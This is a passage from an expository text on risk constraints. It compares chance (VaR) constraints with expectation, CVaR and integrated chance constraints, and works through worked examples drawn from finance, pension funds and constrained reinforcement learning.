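Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, argue that this difference reverses the result. They find that when the trader must satisfy the VaR limit afresh throughout the trading period, risk exposure and the probability of extreme losses are always lower than without a limit. They also find that a limit on the average loss in the tail can always be converted into an equivalent VaR limit, and vice versa. In a working-paper version they called the earlier conclusions "incorrect", but in the published version they say only that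 the earlier concerns "do not apply" under repeated checks.

*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) explains the reason with a closely related model. At each moment, a risk manager estimates the trader's loss over a short window, assuming the position stays fixed. The trader holds a single risky asset, and the model's assumptions make the estimated loss normally distributed. VaR therefore depends only on the size of the position, so capping VaR normally caps the position, which determines how bad the worst losses can be.

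The repeated limit controls severity because the shape of the tail is known. The known shape also makes VaR and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) interchangeable. For a normal loss with a mean close to zero, both are fixed multiples of the standard deviation, so a limit on either one implies a limit on the other. This would no longer hold if a trader could change the shape of the loss as well as its scale.

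Basak and Shapiro say they also analysed a constraint applied repeatedly over time and found that the best plan keeps the same structure. They offer the details only on request, so readers cannot tell how often the constraint applied or what the investor could do between checks. If the investor can trade freely between two distant checks, each interval repeats the original problem over a shorter period. Cuoco and colleagues' result depends on checks that leave no such gap.

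### Whole markets and sudden jumps

The effect of many investors following the same rule might matter more than one investor's losses. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, model an economy in which only some investors face a VaR limit and prices adjust until supply equals demand.

Berkelaar and colleagues conclude that VaR regulation performs well most of the time. The limit usually reduces the volatility of stock returns and makes severe market losses less likely. In some cases, however, extreme losses become more likely, because the constrained investors gamble in very bad states and so raise the risk of the whole market. This typically happens when the tolerance is fairly high or when investors strongly prefer consuming their wealth to keeping it until the final date. Their constrained investors still leave the worst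 states uninsured, as in Proposition 1, so the finding concerns how far the damage spreads and does not change the mechanism that causes it.

Basak and Shapiro's model also simplifies by assuming that prices move smoothly. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) adds sudden falls in the stock price. Investors dislike these jumps, so insurance against them is priced as if they happened more often than they do, and it costs more than its average payout. The paper's model includes an option that lets the investor trade jump risk separately, which keeps the market complete.

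The premium for jumps makes very high state prices more common. Without it, the worst 1% of states begin at a state price of 2.23. If market prices imply twice the true frequency of jumps, they begin at 5.98. An investor who ignores jumps and leaves every state above 2.23 uninsured therefore breaks the constraint, because those states have a total probability of more than 1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such mistakes could explain why many institutions breached their VaR limits in the financial crisis.

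They also conclude that the jump premium "alleviates" the problem of larger losses because it pushes the investor towards full insurance. Their evidence is that, halfway to the final date, the constrained investor's wealth exceeds the unconstrained investor's in more of the bad states than it does without the premium. At the final date, however, their figures show that the constrained investor's shortfall in the abandoned states grows with the premium. With logarithmic utility, the constrained investor's wealth in an abandoned state is 11% below the unconstrained investor's when there is no jump premium, 18% below when market prices imply 1.5 times the true frequency of jumps, and 25% below when they imply twice the frequency. The investor spends more on insurance in the intermediate states and funds part of it by accepting less wealth in the abandoned states.

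### Traders who do not bear the losses

Basak and Shapiro's investor has a strong reason to avoid ruin even without a constraint, since utility falls ever more steeply as wealth approaches zero. That probably explains why the losses in the worst states grow by no more than a tenth. The investor's objective limits how severe these losses are, which the constraint does not do, and many decision-makers have no such objective.

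Armstrong and Brigo consider traders with S-shaped utility curves in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017). The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this kind of curve in 1979 to describe how people respond to gains and losses. A standard example gives a gain of x a utility of x^γ and a loss of x a utility of −λx^γ, where γ is at most 1 and λ is positive. If γ is one half, a loss 100 times as large feels only ten times as bad.

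Such a curve can be rational. A trader may care about pay but not about the bank's results, and limited liability can have the same effect on a company. Brigo says in *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management* that once traders have lost their jobs and reputations, it hardly matters to them how much more the bank loses. Further losses then barely worsen these traders' objective and have no effect on the chance constraint.

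In the Black–Scholes model, the textbook model of option prices, suppose the horizon is one year, the Sharpe ratio is 0.4 and, for simplicity, there is no interest. A trader with no money sells a contract that pays out in the worst 1% of market outcomes. Buyers pay about 2.7 times the average payout for it, because state prices are high in those outcomes. The trader spends the proceeds on a contract that pays out in the other 99%. By promising to pay $36 million in the worst 1%, the trader can gain $1 million the rest of the time. These trades satisfy the 1% chance constraint, and would still satisfy it at a thousand times the scale.

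A CVaR limit would forbid this trade, since the average loss over the worst 1% is $36 million. But Armstrong and Brigo prove that CVaR limits can fail too. Their proof uses a bet with only two results, a moderate gain almost always and an enormous loss with a tiny probability. Their paper *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall* gives a simpler version of the proof.

Suppose the limit requires the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes to be at most $10,000. The trader takes a position that gains $1 million, except for a one in 100,000 chance of losing $1.009 billion. That loss makes up a thousandth of the worst 1% of outcomes, and in the rest the trader gains $1 million. The average over the worst 1% is therefore a loss of $10,000, which just meets the limit.

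With γ = 1/2 and λ = 2, the gain is worth 1,000 units of utility, and the possible billion-dollar loss lowers expected utility by less than one unit. If the trader makes the loss 100 times rarer and 100 times larger, the CVaR stays about the same, but the loss's effect on expected utility falls to a tenth.

The trader must also be able to afford the bet. Armstrong and Brigo assume that state prices rise without bound in the worst outcomes, as they do in the Black–Scholes model whenever the stock's expected return exceeds the interest rate. Selling a claim that pays out only in a rarer disaster then brings in more money for the same average payout, so the trader can finance any gain by making the disaster rare enough. The CVaR limit therefore does not lower the highest expected utility that the trader can approach.

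The theorem is correct, but the two limits still differ in practice. In the example, the disaster's loss times its probability is about $10,100, so the trader needs state prices of about 99 to raise $1 million from nothing. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 over one year, the average state price in the disaster reaches that level only if the disaster's probability is below one in 10³⁰. The loss would then exceed 10³⁴ dollars, which no buyer would expect the trader to pay. In this market the chance constraint permits a free and unlimited bet at odds of 99 to 1, whereas the CVaR limit permits one only at odds that nobody could observe or honour.

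The comparison would be less favourable to CVaR in a market with higher state prices, such as one with a large jump premium. A follow-up, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), drops the assumption of a complete market and concludes that the failure of CVaR limits is not simply due to the idealised model. It defines a risk limit as ineffective if imposing the limit does not reduce the utility available to the worst-case trader, who has limited liability and is otherwise indifferent to risk.

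As a remedy, Armstrong and Brigo propose a second utility function for the risk manager. It scores a loss of x as −x^c, where c is greater than 1, and the trader must keep the average score above a fixed level. If c is 2, making a disaster 100 times rarer and 100 times larger multiplies its contribution to the average by 100, so the trader can't get around the constraint by making losses rarer but proportionally larger. They show that any series of bets that gives the trader unlimited expected utility also makes the risk manager's average score fall without limit, so the constraint eventually forbids such bets.

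Repeated checks can also restrain such a trader. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a VaR or CVaR limit that applies throughout the trading period caps the position unless the asset's Sharpe ratio exceeds a critical value. Above that value, a larger position raises the average gain by more than it worsens the bad outcomes, so VaR sets no upper limit on the position. With no interest and a 1% VaR limit, the critical Sharpe ratio is 2.33 for a one-year window and nearly 12 for a ten-day window, far more than the 0.4 in the examples above. Armstrong and colleagues show that a strict enough limit reduces the utility the trader can obtain.

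This protection depends on the trader holding only the underlying assets. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trader who can also trade derivatives can reach any level of utility by holding a risky binary option that passes today's check, replacing it with another that passes tomorrow's, and so on. Because this trader can choose the shape of the loss as well as its size, a cap on measured risk no longer limits the worst outcome.

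The debt guarantee in plan B has the same payoff structure as a binary option. Suppose the company checked its purchasing agent every week and allowed a 1% chance of failure in the week ahead. A guarantee for a supplier with slightly less than a 1% chance of defaulting each week would pass every check until the supplier defaulted. Over a year, the company would have about a 41% chance of losing the $100 million.

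## How an expectation constraint averages rare harms away

An expectation constraint accounts for the size of a loss. The purchasing company's version, E[L] ≤ $1,000, forbids plan B, the debt guarantee with a 1% chance of losing $100 million, because its average loss is $1 million. But the average weights each loss by its probability, so the constraint allows a loss of any size if it is unlikely enough.

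### Larger losses at smaller probabilities

Suppose the supplier offers a different guarantee, plan D, which has a 0.001% chance of costing the company $100 million and otherwise costs nothing. The average loss is $100 million × 0.00001 = $1,000, so plan D just meets the limit, although it costs as much as plan B when it goes wrong.

In general, a plan that loses S dollars with probability p, and nothing otherwise, satisfies the constraint whenever pS is at most $1,000. It could lose $1 billion with probability one in a million, or $100 billion with probability one in 100 million. The expectation constraint is still an improvement on the chance constraint, which lets the agent multiply the loss by ten without changing its probability. Under the expectation constraint, an agent already at the limit can do this only if the larger loss is a tenth as likely.

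Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on who bears the loss. An insurer with ten million independent contracts like plan D would expect about 100 claims, and its cost per contract would usually come within 20% of $1,000. The average is a good summary of what will happen to this insurer. A company that carries out 100 such plans a year would go 1,000 years, on average, before its first disaster. It would lose nothing until then, but that one loss might bankrupt it.

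The company would also struggle to check the average. If it estimates E[L] from 1,000 sampled futures, there is a 99% chance that none of them includes the disaster, which makes the estimate zero. The estimate would be zero just as often if the loss were $10 billion and the true average $100,000.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual expectation constraint as neutral towards rare but catastrophic violations. Its example is a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route has a fixed cost that satisfies the limit. The short route earns more reward and has a lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears on it, and the cost is then far above the limit. A learning system that uses only averages takes the short route, which is the safer one when measured by expected cost.

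### Gains that offset losses

A second effect arises when L can be negative. Plan E gains $1,000 with probability 99.9% and loses $1.9 million with probability 0.1%. Its average loss is

0.001 × $1,900,000 − 0.999 × $1,000 = $1,900 − $999 = $901

so it passes. If the company counted only losses and treated every gain as zero, the average would be $1,900 and plan E would fail. The frequent small gains cancel just over half of the average harm.

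If the company carried out plan E a thousand times and lost once, it would have $999,000 in gains to set against the $1.9 million. Counting those gains makes sense when the same party receives the gains and suffers the losses, and when the gains arrive in time to pay for the damage. The case for counting them is much weaker if the harm falls on someone else or money cannot repair it.

Counting gains can also remove the limit on how much the agent could lose. Suppose the agent charges $10,000 for a contract that pays out $100 million with probability 0.001%. The average payout is $1,000, but buyers pay more than the average for protection against disasters, as the investors in the previous section did. The agent's average loss is therefore $1,000 − $10,000, or −$9,000. If it sells a thousand of these contracts on the same event, it could lose almost $100 billion, yet its average loss falls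 to −$9 million. The constraint never stops the agent from selling more, because each sale lowers the average loss.

The obvious fix is to cap E[max(L, 0)], the average loss with gains counted as zero. The agent could then sell one contract, with an average loss of just under $1,000, but not two. (Training language models involves the same choice between signed and unsigned harm, since some methods give harmless answers a negative cost.) The fix makes no difference to plan D, which has no gains and passes only because its disaster is so unlikely.

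This repair gives up one of three properties studied in the theory of bank capital. A test is surplus-invariant if the size of a firm's gains cannot affect whether the firm passes, law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution, and conic if any multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable. *Surplus-Invariant, Law-Invariant, and Conic Acceptance Sets Must be the Sets Induced* (2017) shows that a test with all three properties must be a value-at-risk (VaR) test, which in that setting limits the probability that the firm defaults. A cap on E[max(L, 0)] is surplus-invariant and law-invariant but not conic, since a plan with an average loss of $600 can pass while the same plan at double the scale fails. Losing this property is desirable, because a test that accepts every multiple of an acceptable position cannot be sensitive to how much the position might lose.

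### The five plans under both constraints

The table applies the company's two constraints to plans A to E. The chance constraint is P(L > $10,000) ≤ 1%, and the expectation constraint is E[L] ≤ $1,000 with gains included.

| Plan | Loss in a violation | Violation probability | Chance constraint | Average loss | Expectation constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11,000 | 1% | Satisfied | $110 | Satisfied |
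| B | $100 million | 1% | Satisfied | $1 million | Violated |
| C | $11,000 | 2% | Violated | $220 | Satisfied |
| D | $100 million | 0.001% | Satisfied | $1,000 | Satisfied |
| E | $1.9 million | 0.1% | Satisfied | $901 ($1,900 without gains) | Satisfied (violated without gains) |

Plan B satisfies the chance constraint and violates the expectation constraint, and plan C does the reverse, so neither constraint implies the other. Most managers would want to rule out B and allow C, as the expectation constraint does. Plans D and E satisfy both constraints.

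### What one constraint implies about the other

With suitable numbers, an expectation constraint can guarantee a chance constraint. Suppose losses are never negative. Then L is always at least b × 1{L > b}. In a violation this product equals b, which is less than L, and in every other outcome it is zero. Taking averages gives E[L] ≥ b × P(L > b), and therefore

P(L > b) ≤ E[L]/b ≤ d/b

By Markov's inequality, the expectation constraint keeps the company's violation probability at or below d/b, which is $1,000/$10,000, or 10%. That is ten times the tolerance. A plan can come very close to this bound. For example, one that loses $10,001 with probability 9.99% and nothing otherwise has an average loss of about $999, so it satisfies the expectation constraint.

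To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1%, the company would have to lower d to $100. It would then reject plan A because its average loss is $110, even though plan A satisfies the chance constraint.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* relies on the same inequality when it limits a robot's expected number of unsafe steps. But robot training often discounts later steps, so an unsafe step late in the run adds less to the average. The paper proves that the probability of an unsafe run can therefore exceed the tolerance, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The designer can restore the exact guarantee by tightening the constraint, but this rules out more policies.

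Markov's inequality fails once gains count as negative losses. A plan that loses $11,000 with probability 99% and gains $989,000 with probability 1% has an average loss of $1,000. It satisfies the expectation constraint but exceeds the $10,000 limit almost every time.

In the other direction, a chance constraint limits the average only if the planner knows the largest possible loss, M. In outcomes without a violation the loss is at most b, and in the rest it is at most M. The average is therefore at most

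(1 − ε)b + εM

With M at $100 million, this comes to $9,900 + $1 million, or about 1,000 times what the expectation constraint allows. A plan can lose just under $10,000 every time without a single violation, so the first term alone is nearly ten times d, and lowering M cannot bring the total down to d.

Knowing the variance as well as the average gives a stronger result. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, train learning systems with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random cost exceeds its mean by a given amount. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, including one with gains. They show that a cost with mean μ and variance σ² satisfies P(L > b) ≤ ε whenever μ is at most b and

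(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (b − μ)²

The condition on the mean is needed because the right-hand side is a square. A plan with a mean loss of $30,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000 satisfies the inequality above for a $10,000 limit and a 1% tolerance, even though it exceeds the limit almost every time. Tangri and Calliess therefore limit both the mean and the tail.

If a plan's average loss is $1,000, this test allows a standard deviation of at most $905. Plan D's is about $316,000, so the test rejects it, along with plans B and E. But it also rejects plan A, whose standard deviation is $1,094 against a limit of $994, because some other distribution with the same mean and variance would break the chance constraint. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their method accepts fewer policies than the chance constraint does, though no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

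Limiting the variance can also encourage waste. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a two-stage example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy always spends 10 in the second stage, so its total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Another spends 20 after a free first stage and 10 after an expensive one, so its total is always 20 and its variance is zero. A strict enough limit on the variance forbids the first policy and allows the second, even though the second wastes 10 whenever the first stage is free. The Cantelli test also rejects the first policy and accepts the second at a 1% tolerance if the limit on total cost is 22, although neither policy ever costs more than 20.

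### Imposing both constraints

The company could require a plan to satisfy both constraints, which would rule out plans B and C. If violations occur with probability p, they contribute p times their average size to E[L]. When losses are never negative, this means the average size of a violation can be at most d/p.

| Violation probability p | Largest average loss in a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 |
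| 0.1% | $1 million |
| 0.001% | $100 million |
| One in 100 million | $100 billion |

At the full 1% tolerance, the two constraints together cap the average severity of a violation at ten times the $10,000 limit. But the chance constraint only sets a maximum for p, so the agent can choose a smaller value, which allows a more severe violation. Plan D is in the third row.

Lowering the tolerance would not cap the severity that the company allows. A tolerance of 0.01% would rule out plans A and E but leave plan D. A lower d would reduce the severity allowed at each probability, but only in proportion. If the company cut d to $1, plan D would pass again at a probability of one in 100 million.

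The combination permits even larger losses when a plan also has gains. Plan E can lose $1.9 million in a violation, almost twice what the table allows at 0.1%, because its gains offset part of that loss in the average.

### A step and a straight line

Both constraints have the form

E[f(L)] ≤ constant

where the function f assigns a score to each possible loss. For the chance constraint, f is a step: it is 0 up to the limit b and 1 above it, and the constant is ε. For the expectation constraint, f is the straight line f(L) = L, and the constant is d.

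The slope of f is the extra score for one more dollar of loss. Above the limit, the step has a slope of zero, so further losses add nothing to the score. The line has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the millionth dollar adds as much as the first. To keep the average score the same when a large loss becomes ten times larger, the agent has to divide the loss's probability by ten under the line but can leave it unchanged under the step. If f became steeper as losses grew, dividing by ten would not be enough.

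Researchers in finance use the same device to define a family of risk measures called utility-based shortfall risk. Each measure is the amount of cash a planner would have to add to a position to bring the average of f down to a given constant. *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (2025) lists several choices for f. A step function gives VaR. Other choices include powers of the loss, an exponential curve, and two straight lines that meet at zero, with a steeper slope for losses than for gains.

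As a compromise on plan E, suppose the company counts losses in full and multiplies every gain by a weight w between 0 and 1. Plan E's average is then $1,900 − $999w, so it passes only if w is at least about 0.9. Plan D's result is the same for any w.

### The price of harm

Optimisers often handle an expectation constraint by turning it into a price. Let V be a plan's score on the objective. Instead of maximising V subject to E[L] ≤ d, the optimiser maximises

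V − λ(E[L] − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is zero or positive, is the penalty for each dollar of average harm, measured in the objective's units. In reinforcement learning, the usual method subtracts λ times the harm from the reward at every step. Tabas and colleagues describe how the method raises λ during training while the average harm is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. They point out that this guarantees safety only on average, and that the mean of a distribution generally gives no information about its tails.

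The price also measures how much the constraint holds back the objective. If the best plan has an average loss below d, the constraint is not holding anything back and λ is zero. Dhillon and colleagues explain this rule, known as complementary slackness, for language models that have to meet minimum scores on qualities such as harmlessness. Once a model meets a minimum comfortably, training no longer pushes it to do better on that quality. In the same way, a purchasing agent whose best plan averages $300 pays nothing for a little more harm. (Dhillon and colleagues use a variant in which the price rises gradually as the remaining margin shrinks.)

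Suppose that V is the dollar value of the orders a plan is expected to fill, and that λ is 0.5. Doubling plan D's possible loss from $100 million to $200 million raises the average loss by $1,000, so the penalty rises by $500, which counts against the plan as much as $500 of unfilled orders. That is a small deterrent, but the penalty does grow with the size of the disaster. At plan B's probability of 1%, the same extra $100 million would raise the penalty by $500,000.

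Under a chance constraint, the optimiser instead applies a penalty for each percentage point of violation probability, regardless of the violation's size. Making plan D's disaster twice or even a thousand times as large would not increase the agent's penalty.

In the insurance example from the previous section, the agent under the chance constraint bought cover for the late deliveries and left the ten $2 million bankruptcies uninsured, for an average loss of $20,200. The expectation constraint forces it to buy enough cover to bring the average down to $1,000, so the uninsured losses across all 1,000 futures can total at most $1 million.

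At fair prices, the agent does not care where the $1 million of uninsured losses falls, because one dollar of premium lowers the average loss by one dollar whether it covers a late delivery or a bankruptcy. It could leave $100,000 uninsured in each of the ten bankruptcies, or the whole $1 million in one of them. But if insurers charge even slightly more than the fair price for bankruptcy cover, the agent saves money by insuring every late delivery and leaving the entire $1 million uninsured in the bankruptcies. Basak and Shapiro's expected-loss limit avoids this incentive by weighting each dollar of loss by its state price, so losses in states with high state prices use up the allowance faster.

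### Recklessness in an unlikely branch

Plan D is a single bet. When a planner makes decisions over time, an average taken at the start can also permit a policy that is certain to do great harm once some unlikely event has happened. (A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every situation.)

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, illustrate this with a problem they call "squander or save", a variation on Haviv's 1996 example. A person plays a lottery and wins with a small probability q. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or go without. Each choice determines how much the person enjoys life and what fraction of it they spend broke. The constraint caps the average fraction of time spent broke at 30%.

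Chow and Pavone give a version with figures for every choice. After a win, squandering brings an enjoyment of 50 and certain bankruptcy, while saving brings 30 and a 5% risk. Without a win, the yacht brings 20 and a 40% risk, while going without it brings 10 and a 20% risk. They treat the risk figures as probabilities of bankruptcy, which does not change the arithmetic. The table shows the four possible policies when q is 10%.

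| After a win | After no win | Average risk | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | No yacht | 18.5% | 12 |
| Squander | No yacht | 28% | 14 |
| Save | Yacht | 36.5% | 21 |
| Squander | Yacht | 46% | 23 |

Only the first two policies satisfy the constraint, and the second is better. So the optimal policy is to squander after a win, although this leads to certain bankruptcy and the limit was supposed to be 30%.

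The reason is that the likely branch leaves part of the allowance unused. Without a win, the person who forgoes the yacht has a 20% risk, which is ten percentage points below the limit. The policy can spend this surplus in the winning branch. Since that branch has probability q, the risk allowed in it is

20% + 10%/q

At q = 10% the allowed risk is 120%, so nothing the winner does can break the constraint. Chong and colleagues state that squandering is optimal whenever q is below 1/11, but it is already feasible at q = 1/8, where the allowed risk reaches 100%. They stress that the constraint permits the spending because a win is so unlikely, not because of the wealth itself.

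Risk in this example cannot exceed 100%, but a loss in dollars has no upper limit. Suppose the purchasing agent's policy causes no loss unless an event with probability 0.001% occurs, in which case the agent signs a ruinous contract. A limit on the average loss, calculated in advance, permits this policy even though the contract is certain to lose $100 million. These are plan D's figures, but here the agent knows before signing that the event has happened. A chance constraint calculated at the start permits the same policy, because it also limits an average, with each failure counted as one and every other outcome as zero.

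Chow and Pavone propose a way of updating the limit as events unfold. They report that the optimal policy is then to save in both branches, with an enjoyment of 12. This appears to be a mistake, because their equations require only that the updated limits average to at most 30%, and squandering after a win meets that condition with an enjoyment of 14.

Haviv's original example shows the opposite problem, in which an unlucky branch makes the policy too cautious elsewhere. With probability one half, the process enters a branch where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the planner does. Otherwise it reaches a point where the planner can choose $10 per step, or $20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%. The $20 option would meet this limit on its own, but its average with the unlucky branch is 15%, so the planner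 has to take the $10 option. This happens even though the process can no longer enter the unlucky branch when the planner makes the choice.

### Limits on every path

Haviv proposed replacing the average over branches with a sample-path constraint, which requires the limit to hold with probability 1 along every path the process might take. This rules out squandering in "squander or save", because the winner's own path breaks the 30% limit. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, only a lottery winner can afford a yacht, and the sample-path constraint allows only the winner to buy one.

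The sample-path constraint is less strict than a worst-case constraint on each step, because it still averages over time. A process that stays in one branch indefinitely spends a predictable fraction of its time in bad states, so chance variation from step to step evens out. However, the constraint forbids using a good branch to compensate for a bad one.

But in Haviv's own example no policy satisfies it. Whatever the planner does, half of all paths enter the unlucky branch, where the process is in bad states 20% of the time, above the limit of 12.5%. The planners of heating oil production had the same problem when they tried to guarantee supply in all weather.

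Chong and colleagues suggest imposing constraints only on the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, the limit would apply to the two branches the planner can choose between but not to the unlucky one, so the planner could take the $20 option. This is sensible as long as the unlucky branch is beyond anyone's control. If an earlier decision could affect the chance of reaching that branch, nothing would prevent a policy from entering it once it was exempt, and the designer would need a separate limit on the earlier decision.

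Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that an ordinary expectation constraint lets low early costs offset high later ones and low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. They require that after every history the policy might encounter, the expected remaining cost stay below a threshold for the current state. A winner who squanders would fail this test because the expected cost after the win is far above the threshold. Thresholds can differ between states, so a designer could also make Haviv's example feasible by setting a higher one for the unlucky branch.

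The stronger requirement makes the planning problem harder. Under an ordinary expectation constraint, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Gan and Mandal use a small example to show that this is no longer true under the stronger requirement. A process starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a third, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 and the other does nothing. The cost threshold is 0 in the first starting state and 1 everywhere else. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the rewarding action whenever the process began in the second state, but a policy that considers only the current state can never take it, because doing so would exceed the threshold of 0 whenever the process began in the first.

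They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Allowing memory makes the problem easier. Their algorithm finds a policy whose reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible and whose costs exceed each threshold by at most another chosen margin. For a fixed discount factor, its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. The policy can store a running target for future reward and cost instead of its whole history.

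Whether this constraint would stop plan D depends on how the designer models the loss. If the supplier's default is a separate state in which the company still has to pay the $100 million, the expected cost from that state is $100 million, and a $1,000 threshold there forbids the plan. But the designer might instead record an expected cost of $1,000 when the agent signs the guarantee. Then no later state has a large cost still to come, and plan D passes.

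## Constraints that count the size of a violation

A chance constraint scores each loss 1 if it exceeds the limit b and 0 otherwise, while an expectation constraint counts every dollar and lets gains offset losses. One compromise is to count only the dollars above b. Most proposed replacements for the chance constraint build on this idea, although they differ in where they start counting.

### The average excess over the limit

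Let (L − b)⁺ be the excess, which equals L − b when the loss exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. An integrated chance constraint requires

E[(L − b)⁺] ≤ β

where β is the largest average excess that the planner accepts. Willem Klein Haneveld, an operations researcher at the University of Groningen, introduced the constraint in 1986.

Suppose the purchasing company sets β at $100, the average excess of a plan that goes $10,000 over the limit 1% of the time. Plan A goes $1,000 over with probability 1%, so its average excess is $10. Plan C's is $20. The average excess is much larger for the debt guarantees, at $999,900 for plan B and $999.90 for plan D. Plan E's is $1,890, and its frequent gains don't reduce this because any outcome below the limit counts as zero. The constraint therefore allows A and C and forbids B, D and E, which is probably how most purchasing managers would sort them.

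Klein Haneveld, Streutker and van der Vlerk (2009) apply integrated chance constraints to Dutch pension funds in *An ALM model for pension funds using integrated chance constraints* (ALM stands for asset liability management). A typical chance constraint would allow at most a 5% probability that next year's funding ratio, a fund's assets divided by its liabilities, falls below 105%. They call this a qualitative measure of risk and the average shortage a quantitative one. They accept that a qualitative measure may be justified or even preferable in other applications, but consider the size of the shortage obviously relevant to a pension fund.

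The word "integrated" refers to an identity:

E[(L − b)⁺] = ∫ P(L > x) dx, over all x above b

The company loses the dollar just above any level x with probability P(L > x), so adding up these probabilities for every level above b gives the average number of dollars lost above b. A cap β on this average therefore limits the total of the violation probabilities at all those levels. It also limits each of them separately. A loss above x exceeds b by more than x − b, so this one cap implies a chance constraint at every level above b, namely that P(L > x) is at most β/(x − b). With b at $10,000 and β at $100, the probability of losing more than $20,000 is at most 1%, and the probability of losing more than $1.01 million is at most 0.01%.

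However, a bound on the average excess does not limit the probability of exceeding b. A plan that loses $10,050 every time has an average excess of $50, so it satisfies the integrated chance constraint even though it always violates the original $10,000 limit.

Choosing β can also be difficult. Klein Haneveld and colleagues point out that a probability has no units and is familiar to pension fund managers, whereas an acceptable average shortage is harder to specify.

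### Mixing two acceptable plans

A feasible set is convex if every mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. This matters for computation because an optimiser working on a convex problem cannot get stuck at a plan that is better than nearby plans but not the best overall.

Suppose the loss in each possible future is linear in the decision, as it is when the purchasing agent divides a deposit between suppliers. The excess in that future is then the larger of zero and a linear function. Its graph is flat and then slopes upwards, so the excess of a half-and-half mixture of two plans is never more than the average of their excesses. This remains true after averaging over all futures, so if two plans each have an average excess of at most β, any mixture of them does too.

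The chance constraint lacks this property, as the example of the two suppliers showed. Each supplier had a 0.9% chance of keeping the agent's deposit, and the agent could satisfy the constraint by paying $100,000 to either one but not by paying $50,000 to each. The average excess, by contrast, falls from $810 with one supplier to $721 with two, although both figures are above $100.

*On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) proves a more general result for control systems. The designer can score the violation with any function that never decreases and is convex, meaning that its slope never falls. If the quantity being scored is convex in the decision, the feasible set is convex. An expectation constraint is the special case in which the function is a straight line. The 0-or-1 score of a chance constraint isn't convex, because it jumps at the limit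 and then stays flat.

Klein Haneveld and colleagues also derive the integrated chance constraint from the computational problem. If the solver can set its exemption switches partway instead of fully on or off, a future that goes $5,000 over the limit uses a small fraction of an exemption, in proportion to the overrun. The cap on the number of exemptions then becomes a cap on the average number of dollars over the limit.

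Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk (2002) show in *Integrated chance constraints* that, with a finite list of futures, a plan is feasible exactly when, for every group of futures, the probability-weighted sum of L − b over the group is at most β. The sum is largest for the group of all futures in which L exceeds b, but that group depends on the plan. With 1,000 futures there are about 10³⁰⁰ groups, too many for any solver to list. Their algorithm starts with no groups, finds the best plan, adds the group whose constraint that plan violates, and repeats. Klein Haneveld and colleagues report a small problem with 1,000 futures in which the algorithm needed only nine groups.

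Another way to discourage large shortages is to penalize them in the objective, an approach operations researchers call a recourse model. *Integrated Chance Constraints*, a textbook chapter by Klein Haneveld, van der Vlerk and Romeijnders (2020), presents these constraints as a mixture of recourse models and chance constraints. Basak and Shapiro's expected-loss limit is the same kind of constraint, with state prices as weights.

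### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. It is also called superquantile, average value-at-risk and expected shortfall, among other names (Royset). Here the company requires the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes to be at most $10,000, the same figure as the limit b.

The definition seems to require finding the value-at-risk (VaR) first, to know where the worst 1% begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a formula that avoids this step:

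CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[(L − t)⁺]/ε }

Raising t by one dollar adds a dollar to the first term. It also takes a dollar off the excess in every outcome where L is above t, which lowers the second term by P(L > t)/ε. Raising t therefore lowers the total as long as P(L > t) is greater than ε, so the minimum is at VaR, the loss that the plan exceeds with probability ε. The second term is then the average distance beyond VaR within the tail, and the two terms add up to the tail average. An optimiser can search over the plan and t at the same time. With sampled futures and linear losses, this is a linear programme with no binary variables.

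For plan A, the formula gives t + (11,000 − t), or $11,000, for every t between zero and $11,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev take the smallest such t as the VaR, which gives $0, as before. Plan C's CVaR is also $11,000. It loses money in 2% of cases, but the calculation counts only the worst 1%.

Each plan in the running example has only two possible losses, so its loss distribution has jumps. The 1999 paper assumes a distribution without jumps, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to cover them. Plan D's loss of $100 million has a probability of 0.001%, so it makes up one thousandth of the worst 1% of outcomes. The rest of that 1% has no loss, so the average loss across it is $100,000.

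Any plan that meets a CVaR cap at b also meets the chance constraint with the same ε. If a plan had more than a 1% chance of exceeding $10,000, every outcome in its worst 1% would be above $10,000, and so would their average. The reverse does not hold, since plans A and B both satisfy the chance constraint but fail the CVaR cap.

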